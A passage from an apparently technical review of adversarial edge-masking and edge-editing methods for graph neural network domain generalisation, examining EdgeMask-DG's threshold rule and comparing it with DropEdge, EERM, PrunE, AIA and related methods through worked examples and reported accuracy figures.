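In other words, the adversary keeps an edge if its presence raises the loss by more than $\lambda/m$ and deletes it otherwise. (In the version with a budget, $\lambda$ is the penalty that the budget implies, and is 0 if the budget isn't binding.)

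The triangle with features −2, 1.5 and 1.5 is an example of the rule. The features add up to +1, so the label is positive, and the network trained on rings has weights $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. If both directions of an edge share one mask value, each edge adds 0.4 times its mask value times the sum of the features at its ends. The table gives the rate of change of the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$ at the worst mask.

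| Edge between nodes with features | Sum of the features | Change in loss per unit of mask | Worst mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.11 | 1 |
| −2 and 1.5 (the other such edge) | −0.5 | +0.11 | 1 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | −0.66 | 0 |

The worst mask keeps both misleading edges and deletes the helpful one. The loss is 0.31 on the full triangle, 0.60 with no edges and 0.80 under this mask.

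The threshold is tiny on the citation graphs. In the ACM collection, an edge passes if strengthening it raises the loss, summed over all papers, at a rate above 0.0006, so almost any edge that misleads the classifier would pass.

Bhattacharya and Manwani point out that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the loss for a single edge is $(s - 0.4)^2$ and $\lambda$ is close to zero. The conditions hold at $s = 1$, where the loss is 0.36, and at $s = 0$, where it is 0.16. They also hold very near $s = 0.4$, which is almost the least harmful mask. Gradient steps that raise the loss move away from 0.4, but they could easily stop at 0 rather than 1.

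To get an exact solution, Bhattacharya and Manwani also analyse a linear approximation of the loss around the mask that deletes every edge. Strong duality holds for this version, and the best mask is 1 for edges above the threshold and 0 for those below. But the approximation scores each edge as if it were the first one in an empty graph. In a network with two or more layers that gives nodes no unmasked access to their own features, a single edge in an otherwise empty graph has almost no effect on the output, because the message it carries in the second layer is nearly zero. All the slopes are then 0, and the rule deletes every edge for any positive $\lambda$. The paper's masked formula describes such a network, because it sums over neighbours only.

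### How to read a mask value

By the threshold rule, an edge with a value near 0 helps the classifier or barely affects it, while an edge with a value near 1 misleads it. Spurious edges help in the training domains by definition, and edges in the stable subgraph also help if the classifier uses them, so both should get low values. The mask stress-tests the current classifier, and treating the edges it keeps as the trustworthy part of the graph would be a mistake.

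Some of Bhattacharya and Manwani's descriptions don't fit this. In Section 4.3 they write that edges with low mask values are ones the mask network treats as uninformative, and that ignoring them helps the task network focus on structures that are robust across domains. Uninformative edges do get low values, but so do the most informative ones, which an effective adversary deletes because they are informative.

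Their Appendix E.3 contains a more direct contradiction. It gives the right update rule, in which the mask value rises if $\partial \ell / \partial s_e$ exceeds $\lambda/m$ and falls if it is smaller. But it then suggests that spurious edges have a large positive derivative and that the mask network therefore weakens them. Under the update rule, the mask network would strengthen them. It's also unclear why a spurious edge would raise the loss on the source graphs, where it should help prediction.

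Part of this explanation still holds once the sign is corrected, because the adversary weakens spurious edges and the classifier learns to predict without relying on them. But the adversary also weakens stable edges.

Under this rule, a larger $\lambda$ also raises the threshold so that fewer edges survive, which means the penalty encourages heavy masking rather than preventing it. Accuracy varied by little more than a point when Bhattacharya and Manwani tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 on one citation split. Penalising the mean of $1 - s_e$ instead would move the threshold to $-\lambda/m$, and the adversary would delete only edges that lower the loss by more than $\lambda/m$. Then $s_e = 0$ would at least identify an edge that the classifier depends on.

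### Where masking repairs the classifier

In the ring example, worst-case training gives the right answer. The network with weights 0.2 and 0.4 outputs 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1 on a ring whose features add up to +1. If every node has the same feature, every edge helps, and the adversary deletes them all. The output falls to 0.2, which is still correct but much closer to an error.

Suppose the network trains on both the full rings and the empty ones, and must output at least 1 on the correct side for each. The constraints are $w_1 + 2w_2 \geq 1$ and $w_1 \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that meet both are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. This network only adds up the features, so no mask can change its output. On the star that the original network got wrong, with a hub of −2 and four leaves of +1, it outputs +2, which is correct.

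The adversary is only partly responsible for this result, because training on the empty rings alone gives the same weights. One could delete all the edges from the start and skip the second network. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always trying a model on graphs without edges. An adversary can be worth adding only if some edges are useful in new domains and the classifier learns to keep using them.

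### What robustness costs when edges matter

Suppose instead that the label is the sign of the degree-weighted sum of the features. For the star this sum is −4, so its label is negative. If the same five nodes are connected in a ring, each node has two neighbours, so the sum becomes 2 × 2 = +4 and the label is positive. A network with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$ outputs −4 for the star and +4 for the ring, so it classifies both graphs correctly.

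If the adversary deletes all the edges, the two graphs become identical but keep their opposite labels. Any classifier must then give both graphs the same prediction, and its average loss is lowest, at $\log 2$ (about 0.69), when it gives each label probability 1/2. Since the adversary can always do this, no classifier can have an average worst-case loss below $\log 2$ on this pair.

The network with $w_2 = 1$ does worse than that. In the ring, the adversary can keep the two edges that touch the −2 node and delete the other three. The endpoint features of each remaining edge add up to −1, so the output is −2, which is wrong and gives a loss of 2.13. Even if the star contributes only 0.69, the average loss is 1.41. In this linear model, worst-case training on the two graphs has a unique solution, with both weights equal to 0, so it replaces a perfect classifier with one that guesses.

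The adversary can change an input so much that the old label no longer fits. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues studied this problem in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), using synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. To match the citation graph Cora, they set the probability of a connection to 0.63 per cent within a class and 0.15 per cent between classes. A typical node has about three neighbours from its own class and one or none from the other. Because they generated the graphs themselves, they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after a change to its edges.

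With these probabilities, each neighbour of known class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. If a node's own features carry no information about its class, and it has three neighbours from class 1 and one from class 2, its probability of being in class 1 is about 95 per cent. If a mask deletes the three class-1 neighbours, the probability of class 2 becomes 81 per cent, but the training loss is still computed with class 1 as the only correct answer.

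When the features were moderately informative, with class means one standard deviation apart, connecting a node to just three nodes from the other class changed its most likely class in 46.8 per cent of cases. Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. All the graph networks they tested were over-robust to some degree. A network that ignores edges is the extreme case, because no change to the edges can affect its predictions.

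They also calculated the best possible accuracy with and without edges. At the same feature strength, it was 68.4 per cent from features alone and 91.7 per cent with edges, so a classifier that no mask could affect would lose at least 23 points. With class means three standard deviations apart, the gap was only about 5 points (92.6 and 97.4 per cent). These figures probably overstate the loss for an ordinary GNN, since the best classifier with edges also used the true labels of the other nodes.

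Gosch and colleagues prove that there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy in classifying a newly added node if the adversary can make only changes that leave the node's most likely class the same. EdgeMask-DG has no such restriction, and applying one would require knowing how edges and labels are related, which is what the classifier is being trained to learn.

### From masked source graphs to a new domain

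If every target graph were a masked copy of a source graph, with the same nodes and labels, the loss on the target could be no higher than the worst-case loss. Real target graphs contain different nodes, so the argument needs the weaker assumption that a change of domain harms the classifier no more than the worst mask on a source graph does. The labels must also remain valid under the masks, or the classifier will learn to ignore edges it should use.

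This assumption is more plausible for some shifts than for others. A mask can lower the density of the German Twitch network, which has about 32 connections per user, to that of the English one, which has about 10, but no mask can raise the English network's density to match the German one. Adding edges first helps a little, but Bhattacharya and Manwani report that this increases the number of edges in the Twitch networks by only 41 per cent on average, which would raise the English figure to about 14.

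The fixed-features assumption doesn't help here, because it leaves open which edge patterns, if any, will still predict the label in a new domain.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove that methods that generate or infer their own training environments need further assumptions. In their example, each graph consists of a stable piece and a spurious piece. The stable piece indicates the correct label 80 per cent of the time in both training domains, while the spurious piece does so 90 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other. The stable piece is easy to identify when the domains are kept apart. When they are mixed in equal parts, both pieces indicate the correct label 80 per cent of the time, and swapping their roles gives exactly the same data. Any algorithm given only the mixture must therefore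 fail either in the original case or in the swapped one.

EdgeMask-DG doesn't compare its source domains, so in this example it would be in the same position as an algorithm that sees only the mixture.

If an adversary can delete only one of the two pieces, it will probably delete the one that predicts the label better. This helps when that piece is the spurious one. But when the stable piece is right 90 per cent of the time and the spurious piece 70 per cent, the adversary pushes the classifier towards the spurious piece. Chen, Bian and colleagues describe a similar danger for methods that build new graphs from the pieces they have identified. If a method mistakes the spurious piece for the stable one, its new graphs destroy the real relation between the stable piece and the label. They say this danger also applies to adversarial augmentation, including the edge-editing method of Wu and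 colleagues.

The problem is solvable under two proposed assumptions. The first is that every spurious pattern's relation to the label differs between at least two training domains, while the stable pattern's relation stays the same. The second is that the stable and spurious patterns are not equally strong predictors of the label. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the data, and a mask alone cannot make it true, because deleting edges from two similar domains doesn't reveal how a third will differ.

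Bhattacharya and Manwani's lemmas describe the best mask for a fixed classifier on a single source graph. They don't prove a link between worst-case loss on the source graphs and accuracy on an unseen graph. Bhattacharya and Manwani's "core hypothesis" is that robustness to such masks carries over to new domains.

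## Other ways of deleting and adding edges during training

EdgeMask-DG weakens the edges whose removal would hurt the classifier most. Other methods delete edges at random, follow a fixed rule, or train an adversary with a different aim. They also serve as baselines for the mask, because a learned adversary is worth its extra complexity only if it beats simpler ways of changing the graph.

### Random deletion

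DropEdge, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes a fixed share of the edges at random in each training epoch. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it was originally meant to reduce over-smoothing in deep networks. Every layer mixes a node's representation with those of its neighbours, so after many layers the nodes in a well-connected region have almost the same representation. Removing edges slows this down.

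Random deletion also gives the classifier more varied neighbourhoods to learn from. Take the databases paper with neighbours (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a classifier that answers "databases" when the first number of the averaged representation exceeds 0.75. If each edge survives with probability 0.5, there are eight equally likely neighbourhoods, including the empty one, where the paper keeps its own vector. The classifier gets the four that include (0, 1) wrong, so training pushes it towards a lower threshold.

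An adversary would always choose the hardest of the eight, which keeps only the networking neighbour and gives the representation (0.5, 0.5). A networking paper whose only remaining neighbour is about databases gets the same representation, so no classifier could separate the two papers. Random deletion is weaker than an adversary, but it produces a mix of easy and hard cases.

*ADEdgeDrop* reports results for DropEdge on six graphs, with training and test nodes taken from the same graph in each case. Adding DropEdge to a GCN changed accuracy by less than 2 points on five of them, including a loss of 1.2 points on Chameleon. On UAI, a network of linked web pages, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 54.8 per cent.

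### Rules based on degrees and features

Chen and colleagues delete edges by a rule that protects nodes with few neighbours. An edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. The weight is 0.5 if both nodes have two neighbours and 0.11 if both have nine. The method can delete only the share $\alpha$ of edges with the lowest weights, and it keeps each of these with probability $\rho$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.4$, it deletes 30 per cent of all edges on average.

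They reason that low-weight edges are more likely to be noise, while an edge to a poorly connected node may be crucial to the graph's structure. Any benefit could also come from more even degrees, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found improved accuracy. The rule tends to even out the degrees because it removes edges between well-connected nodes. But it can't help with a simple star, where every edge has the same weight.

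The method then adds edges between papers in the same feature cluster. A pair in a cluster of $\delta$ papers has weight $1/\delta$, so pairs in small clusters are more likely to receive an edge. Without this weighting, most of the new edges would fall in large clusters, since a cluster of 200 papers contains 19,900 pairs and a cluster of 10 contains only 45.

Chen and colleagues trained a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the messages from a node's neighbours, on two of three citation collections and tested it on the third. The table gives the micro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall over all papers and research areas, as a percentage.

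| Change during training | Tested on Citationv1 | Tested on DBLPv7 | Tested on ACMv9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 63.7 | 56.5 |
| Random edge deletion | 70.7 | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| Random edge addition | 69.0 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| Random feature masking | 72.2 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Low-weight deletion | 73.5 | 72.6 | 69.1 |
| Low-weight deletion and cluster edges | 74.8 | 72.5 | 69.4 |

Random deletion raised the score by 7 to 8 points, and choosing edges by the rule added another 1 to 4. Most of the gain therefore came from deleting edges at random.

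Feature masking, which hides some of the words in the abstracts but leaves the citations alone, did about as well as random edge deletion. This suggests that part of the gain has little to do with structural shift. The network may have overfitted its training papers, in which case any random disturbance would help. This could be checked on new papers from the training collections, where reducing overfitting should also raise scores.

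The cluster edges had a less predictable effect. In a separate test on ACMv9, Chen and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each research area. Plain training scored 53.6 per cent. Adding cluster edges to the complete citation graph gave 52.5, but training on the cluster edges alone gave 68.4. The full method was barely better, at 68.8.

So the network did almost as well when it trained without citations as with a selection of them. Adding cluster edges to the complete citation graph failed, and EdgeMask-DG* builds a graph of that kind before masking it. Its mask would have to achieve what deleting low-weight edges achieves here.

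### Generators that simulate new domains

The method of Wu and colleagues, Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM), creates several edited copies of a graph and trains a classifier to do equally well on all of them. It can work with a single source graph. Each of its $K$ generators produces one copy, which stands in for a different domain. If $L_k$ is the classifier's loss on copy $k$, the classifier's weights $\theta$ minimise

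$$\text{Var}(L_1, \ldots, L_K) + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k$$

while the generators maximise the variance. The number $\beta$ sets how much the average loss matters compared with the differences between copies.

Maximising variance leads to different edits from maximising loss. With two generators, the variance depends only on the gap between their losses. The gap is largest when one generator makes the task as hard as possible and the other makes it as easy as possible, for instance by connecting papers that share a label. EdgeMask-DG has no counterpart to this second generator. The classifier can reduce the variance by ignoring the edges, but it is also trained to reduce the average loss, which favours using the edges if they help.

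The generators can add edges as well as delete them. For each node, a generator samples $s$ other nodes and flips the connection to each, adding an edge if there was none and removing the existing edge otherwise. The number $s$ limits how far the copy can differ from the original. In a sparse graph, most of these edits will be additions at first. A paper in the ACM collection has about 3 neighbours among 9,359 possible ones, so if all choices are about equally likely at first, fewer than one edit in a thousand deletes an edge.

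An edge is either present or absent, so the loss has no gradient with respect to an edit. Wu and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, which samples edits, measures a reward and makes the sampled edits more likely in proportion to that reward. Suppose a generator chooses among three partners for a node with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it samples the second and gets a reward of 1, a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15.

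The reward in their pseudocode is the variance, which is never negative, so every sampled edit becomes more likely unless the variance is zero. Only larger increases over many samples distinguish good edits from bad ones. All $K$ generators also receive the same reward, which makes it hard to tell which of a generator's edits helped. The appendix text suggests using the inverse of the loss as the reward instead, which would favour edits that make the task easier. The generators take several steps for each step of the classifier, whereas in EdgeMask-DG the classifier takes five steps for each step of the mask network.

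Wu and colleagues prove that their objective finds a valid solution if the relation between the spurious part of the data and the label varies arbitrarily between environments. Their generators can't ensure this variation, because they edit only the edges, not the features or labels.

EERM mostly beat plain training in their experiments, but often by small margins. They trained on the German Twitch network alone and tested on five others, where EERM improved the score by up to 7 per cent. On Facebook-100, they compared the two methods on three test graphs with three sets of training graphs. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.6, and all the scores were between 50 and 57 per cent on a task with two classes. They also trained on computer science papers from before 2011 and tested on papers from 2018 to 2020. EERM raised accuracy from 41.5 to 44.9 per cent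 with one GNN and from 36.7 to 39.0 with another.

EERM also beat plain training on versions of Cora and an Amazon product network that both had artificial spurious features. When Wu and colleagues removed these features at prediction time, accuracy on the training graph fell much more after plain training than after EERM, so the plainly trained model had relied on them more. It's less clear why editing edges should help with spurious features. The variance penalty may be responsible, and comparing EERM with random edits under the same penalty would help test this.

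### What other adversaries control

In *ADEdgeDrop*, the adversary disturbs the network that chooses which edges to keep. This edge predictor scores each edge, and the method keeps edges that score at least $\mu$. The predictor learns from feature similarity, to keep edges between similar nodes. The adversary adds a number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each score, and adjusts these numbers over five gradient steps to raise the predictor's loss. If $\mu = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$, it can delete an edge that scores 0.8 by lowering the score to 0.65, but it can't delete an edge that scores 0.9, because it can only lower that score to 0.75.

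The adversary isn't trained to raise the classifier's loss, unlike the one in EdgeMask-DG. The predictor's loss, as printed, is odd because it includes terms only for edges between similar nodes, so a predictor could minimise it by keeping every edge. The adversary can raise this loss only by lowering the scores of those edges, although the method's stated aim is to remove unimportant edges.

An ablation compares the method with a version that has the same edge predictor but no adversary. With a GCN, the adversary raised accuracy from 70.8 to 72.1 per cent on the citation graph Citeseer and from 50.4 to 52.3 per cent on Chameleon. The gains on the two other graphs were below 1 point. On Citeseer, the version without the adversary did worse than random deletion, which scored 71.6 per cent.

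In AD-GCL, by Suresh and colleagues, an adversary sets the probability of dropping each edge, with a penalty on the share of edges dropped. The adversary learns without labels, so it may remove edges that matter for the eventual task as readily as edges that don't.

*TRACI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary that adds noise to the nodes' features and to the output of the first network layer instead of changing edges. A bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the noise. The adversary tries to maximize the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions and the squared differences in noise between connected nodes. For two connected nodes and a single feature, the squared difference is 0 if both get noise of +0.6, and $1.2^2 = 1.44$ if one gets +0.6 and the other −0.6.

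Zhao and colleagues expect noise that differs between neighbours to be harder for the network. But averaging over a neighbourhood partly cancels such noise, since +0.6 and −0.6 average to 0, so it could instead be easier. TRACI's second component does use the source domains. It estimates the distribution of hidden features for each class in each source graph, then mixes a node's features with samples from the distributions of its class.

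Their ablation adds the components one at a time, again training on two citation collections and testing on the third. On DBLPv7, a plain GCN had a micro-F1 of 65.6 per cent. Mixing raised this to 67.6, noise on the hidden layer to 69.1, noise on the input features to 72.0, and the preference for different noise on neighbours to 73.0. Input noise also made the largest difference on the other two collections. The ablation doesn't include random noise of the same size, so we can't tell from it how much the adversary contributes.

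TRACI does not change the edges, yet its gains on unseen citation graphs are similar in size to those of Chen and colleagues. Better scores on these graphs are therefore weak evidence that a method has dealt with spurious edges. Comparing the two papers' final scores is risky because their baselines differ widely. A plain GIN tested on ACMv9 scored 56.5 per cent in one paper and 13.3 per cent in the other.

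### Training against edge attacks

In the version of adversarial training used in research on attacks, an attack adds and deletes edges within a budget at each step to mislead the current classifier, which then trains on the altered graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that earlier studies gave a misleading impression of how well this works, because they trained and tested on the same graph. The test nodes and their original edges were available during training, so a classifier could store the original graph and use it whenever it received an altered one. It would then be perfectly robust without being any better at handling new edges.

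Earlier studies combined adversarial training with self-training, in which one network predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second network trains on those predictions. Since the predictions come from the original graph, they give the second network information about the unaltered test nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues tested the two techniques separately on the citation graph Cora, with an attack that changed 10 per cent of the edges. Self-training produced most of the robustness, and adversarial training alone could even make a GCN less robust.

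Domain generalisation avoids the testing flaw because the target graph is new, but a similar shortcut exists during training. EdgeMask-DG trains its task network on the same source papers in every epoch, and a paper's word counts are almost enough to identify it. If the network receives each node's own features, it could memorise the label for each set of word counts and reach a low training loss under any mask, while learning very little that applies to new papers. Measuring the loss under adversarial masks on source papers held out of training would reveal this.

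The architecture also matters. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues used networks that learn how much weight to give a node's own features, its neighbours' features, the features two steps away, and so on. Unlike a GCN, such a network can learn to use the edges less. In tests on nodes held out of training in the Cora-ML graph, an attack reduced the network's accuracy about a quarter as much after adversarial training as after standard training.

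They also argue that a budget for the whole graph is too loose. A budget of 5 per cent of the edges in Cora-ML allows 798 changes, but a node has fewer than 6 neighbours on average, so an attacker could replace a node's entire neighbourhood. Their attack therefore limits the changes at each node as well. A similar limit might help an adversarial mask keep its labels valid. In the earlier example of a node with three neighbours from class 1 and one from class 2, deleting the edges to all three class-1 neighbours changed the most likely class. If the mask can delete only one edge, the probability of class 1 is still at least 81 per cent.

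Some defences don't train against an adversary. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who alters the graph before training. They argue that the altered edges do the most damage when the network learns from them together with the original node features. One of their remedies trains on the features first and introduces the edges later, and another introduces them gradually. On Cora, with changes amounting to 20 per cent of the edges, these remedies raised the accuracy of an existing defence from 75.2 per cent to 80.0 and 81.2 per cent.

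These studies measure resistance to attacks, so they don't show whether that resistance carries over to natural shift. Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by applying MAT, an adversarial training method designed for data such as images, to the citation collections. MAT scored about the same as a plain GCN on DBLPv7 but lower on Citationv1 (58.9 against 63.9 per cent) and ACMv9 (58.5 against 62.0 per cent). MAT doesn't attack edges, so this is only a hint, but it shows that adversarial training can make a classifier perform worse in a new domain.

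### Random and learned deletion at the same budget

Deleting and adding edges can raise accuracy, as in augmentation, or lower it, as in an attack. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared an augmentation method, UGS, with an attack, Viking, on three citation graphs. When both changed the same share of the edges, a two-layer GCN was far more accurate with UGS. This confirms that the choice of edges matters, but UGS only removes edges, while Viking also adds them. The comparison also leaves out random deletion, which would show whether UGS chooses edges well or Viking merely chooses them badly.

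Liu, Zhang and colleagues then built a single method that can either raise or lower accuracy. It raises accuracy by removing edges between nodes of different classes and adding edges between nodes of the same class, and lowers it by doing the reverse. Across four kinds of GNN and three graphs, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.3 points when the method was used to raise it and fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points when it was used to lower it.

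When homophily is high, an adversarial mask weakens edges much as the harmful version does, but it is meant to make training harder, not to produce a better graph. A poor result from a network trained once on the masked graph would therefore be weak evidence against changing the mask throughout training.

*ADEdgeDrop* makes the most direct comparison of random and learned deletion. It trains a new GCN on the edges that the method kept in its best training iteration, and a second GCN on a graph with the same number of edges removed at random.

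| Graph | Edges deleted | Random deletion | Learned deletion | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 32.0% | 67.7 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| Pubmed | 1.4% | 78.5 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| ACM | 15.0% | 87.8 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Chameleon | 25.0% | 47.1 | 48.5 | 47.7 |

Learned deletion gave higher accuracy on all four graphs, but the differences were between 2 and 14 of the 1,000 test nodes per graph. The learned graph also had an advantage because it came from the best of many iterations, while the random graph was a single draw. On Citeseer, both were worse than the complete graph.

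Training and test nodes came from the same graph in this experiment, so it doesn't show which kind of deletion better prepares a network for a new domain. Chen and colleagues did compare deletion methods across domains, but with a fixed rule instead of a learned one. In their tests on Citationv1, deleting low-weight edges beat deleting random edges at every share of edges they tried.

A fair comparison for an adversarial mask would shuffle the mask's values among the edges of the same graph at each training step. This would weaken the edges by the same total amount, so any difference in accuracy on an unseen domain would come from the adversary's choice of edges.

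## Masks that try to keep the stable part of the graph

An effective adversarial mask gives low values to the edges that help the classifier, whether they are stable or spurious. Other methods train a mask to help the classifier instead. The mask selects a subgraph, the classifier predicts from it, and an extra objective pushes the selection towards edges that should matter in every domain. If the selection matches the stable subgraph, the rest of the graph can change without affecting the prediction. Most of these methods classify whole graphs, such as molecules.

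### A test with a known answer

Chemists can't always say which bonds in a molecule determine its label, so researchers test these masks on artificial graphs. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization*, describe a common test called Spurious-Motif. Each graph joins a small shape, the motif (a house, a cycle or a crane), to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). Only the motif determines the label. Each motif appears with one particular base at a rate of $b$ and with each of the other two at a rate of $(1-b)/2$.

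At $b = 1/3$, the base contains no information about the label. At $b = 0.9$, a classifier that uses only the base is right on 90 per cent of the training graphs. Its accuracy is 33 per cent on test graphs where every pairing is equally common.

A later version, GOOD-Motif, changes the bases themselves. Sui and colleagues trained on wheels, trees and ladders and tested on paths, whose nodes form a single line. In another split, the training graphs have 17 nodes on average and the test graphs have 87.

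Random deletion does badly here because it damages the motif. A house has five nodes and six edges, so if each edge survives with probability 0.8, the house stays intact only 26 per cent of the time. A house that loses the edge shared by its roof and walls becomes a five-node cycle, which belongs to a different class. In the tests of Sui and colleagues, random deletion lowered accuracy on paths from 68.7 to 45.1 per cent.

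### Selecting the stable subgraph

Three methods from 2022 select the stable subgraph directly. DIR, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, selects part of each graph and attaches it to the unselected part of another. The new graph takes the label of the selected part, so a house motif moved from a tree base to a ladder base keeps the label "house". This should stop the classifier from relying on the base.

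The recombination makes the problem worse if the mask selects the wrong part. Chen, Bian and colleagues give an example with two classes, in which the stable piece matches the label in 75 per cent of graphs and the spurious piece matches it in 85 per cent. If DIR selects the spurious piece, that piece still matches the label in 85 per cent of the new graphs, but the stable piece now comes from a random graph and matches in only 50 per cent. Training on the new graphs therefore reinforces the choice of the spurious piece.

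GSAT, by Miao, Liu and Li, looks for the smallest subgraph that contains enough information to predict the label. CIGA, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, compares graphs with the same label and selects the parts that have the most in common. For example, two graphs labelled "house" should both contain a house, even if their bases differ.

CIGA fails when the spurious piece predicts the label better than the stable piece does. Suppose there are two classes, and the stable piece matches the label 80 per cent of the time and the spurious piece 90 per cent. Two graphs with the same label then have the same stable piece with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same spurious piece with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. CIGA selects the spurious piece because graphs with the same label share it more often.

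### Removing edges instead of selecting them

PrunE, the method of Yao and colleagues, is based on the idea that it's easier to recognise edges that don't matter than edges that do. A few spurious edges may predict the label well, but most are poor predictors. If a mask has to select a small subgraph, it may include some of the predictive spurious edges and omit part of the house. Removing only a quarter of the edges allows the mask to start with the uninformative ones and keep the whole house, though some spurious edges will also remain.

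A graph neural network computes a representation of every node, and a small network turns each pair of connected nodes into a probability $p_{ij}$ of keeping the edge between them. During training, PrunE samples edges with these probabilities and classifies the resulting graph. (The printed sampling formula sets every edge to 1, so it presumably applies only to the edges that the sample keeps.) The mask and the classifier both minimise

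$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_s$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The graph-size constraint $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the squared difference between the share of edges kept and a target $\eta$, averaged over graphs:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\text{edges kept}}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \eta\right)^2$$

Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of edges in the graph. With $\eta = 0.75$, the mask should keep 30 edges of a 40-edge graph. If it keeps 38, the share is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.04, which adds 0.4 to the loss when $\lambda_1 = 10$. The penalty rises if the mask keeps too few or too many edges, whereas the penalty in EdgeMask-DG always favours lower mask values.

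The probability-alignment term $\mathcal{L}_s$ takes the K per cent of edges with the lowest probabilities and pushes them towards a small number $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_s|}\sum_{e_{ij} \in \mathcal{E}_s} |p_{ij} - \epsilon|, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_s$ is that set of edges. In a graph of ten edges with K = 50, suppose the five lowest probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Since $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the term equals 0.12. A large K also pushes down some edges of the motif, and the classification loss then has to push them back up. Yao and colleagues therefore give this term a small weight, usually 0.01 or 0.001. Accuracy on paths was 91.6 per cent with $\epsilon = 0.01$ but 74.5 per cent with $\epsilon = 0.5$, which leaves the weakest edges half present.

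The two terms can conflict. If the five weakest of ten edges reach a probability of 0.1 and the other five stay at 1, the graph keeps 55 per cent of its edges on average and falls short of a 75 per cent target. With $\lambda_1 = 10$, this shortfall adds about 0.4 to the loss, while the alignment term, with a weight of 0.01, can never add more than 0.01. So the size constraint mostly determines how much the mask removes.

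Yao and colleagues argue that the size constraint removes only spurious edges if $\eta$ is suitable. If the mask keeps a graph that lacks the stable subgraph, replacing an equally large piece of it with the stable subgraph leaves the size unchanged and makes the prediction more certain, so the loss falls. The argument depends on the stable subgraph predicting the label better than any piece it could replace. That condition holds in Spurious-Motif, where the motif always determines the label, but it can fail when labels are noisy and a spurious piece matches them more often than the stable subgraph does.

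The PrunE paper also claims that the best mask keeps little except the stable subgraph. Its proof assumes that each remaining spurious edge has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The mask then keeps about as many edges as the stable subgraph contains, which meets the size target only if $\eta$ equals the stable subgraph's share of the graph. The paper puts that share at about half for the graphs in the first GOOD-Motif split, but it reports that $\eta = 0.5$ removed motif edges and made the method fail, and that values of 0.75 or more worked better. So in practice, PrunE works by leaving a fair number of spurious edges in the graph.

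### An adversary that spares the stable part

Adversarial Invariant Augmentation (AIA), by Sui and colleagues, trains both kinds of mask. A stable mask rates how much each edge matters to the label, and an adversarial mask tries to raise the classifier's loss. AIA combines them as

$$\mathbf{M} = (1 - \mathbf{M}_{sta}) \odot \mathbf{M}_{adv} + \mathbf{M}_{sta}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the values edge by edge. If the adversarial value is 0.2, an edge with a stable rating of 0.9 keeps 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92 of its strength, while an edge rated 0.1 keeps 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. The combined value never falls below the stable rating, so the stable mask limits how far the adversary can weaken an edge. AIA masks the nodes' features in the same way.

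The adversary maximises the classification loss minus a penalty on how far its mask moves the graph's representation from the original. The classifier and the stable mask minimise the sum of two losses, one for the graph under the stable mask alone and one for the graph under the combined mask. The stable part must therefore be enough to predict the label, and the prediction must stay correct when the rest of the graph changes. At test time, the classifier uses the stable mask.

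Another term is meant to keep the average stable rating near a chosen share, which was 0.5 on the motif graphs and 0.1 on Molhiv, a set of molecules. The printed version is a plain difference between the average and the share, so the share would have no effect on training. The experiments presumably used a distance instead. Sui and colleagues say the share needs careful tuning for each dataset.

The adversary may be less effective because it trains on graphs under its own mask, without the protection of the stable mask. It can therefore learn to target the house's edges, where the combined mask cancels most of its effect, and do little to the ladder. Training it on the combined mask would direct it at the edges it can actually weaken.

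AIA changes the base more than the motif. Sui and colleagues measured how much the altered graphs varied during training, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIA scored 0.51 for the bases and 0.26 for the motifs, while random deletion scored 0.93 and 0.97. EERM also edits graphs to imitate new domains, but it has no separate mask to protect the stable part.

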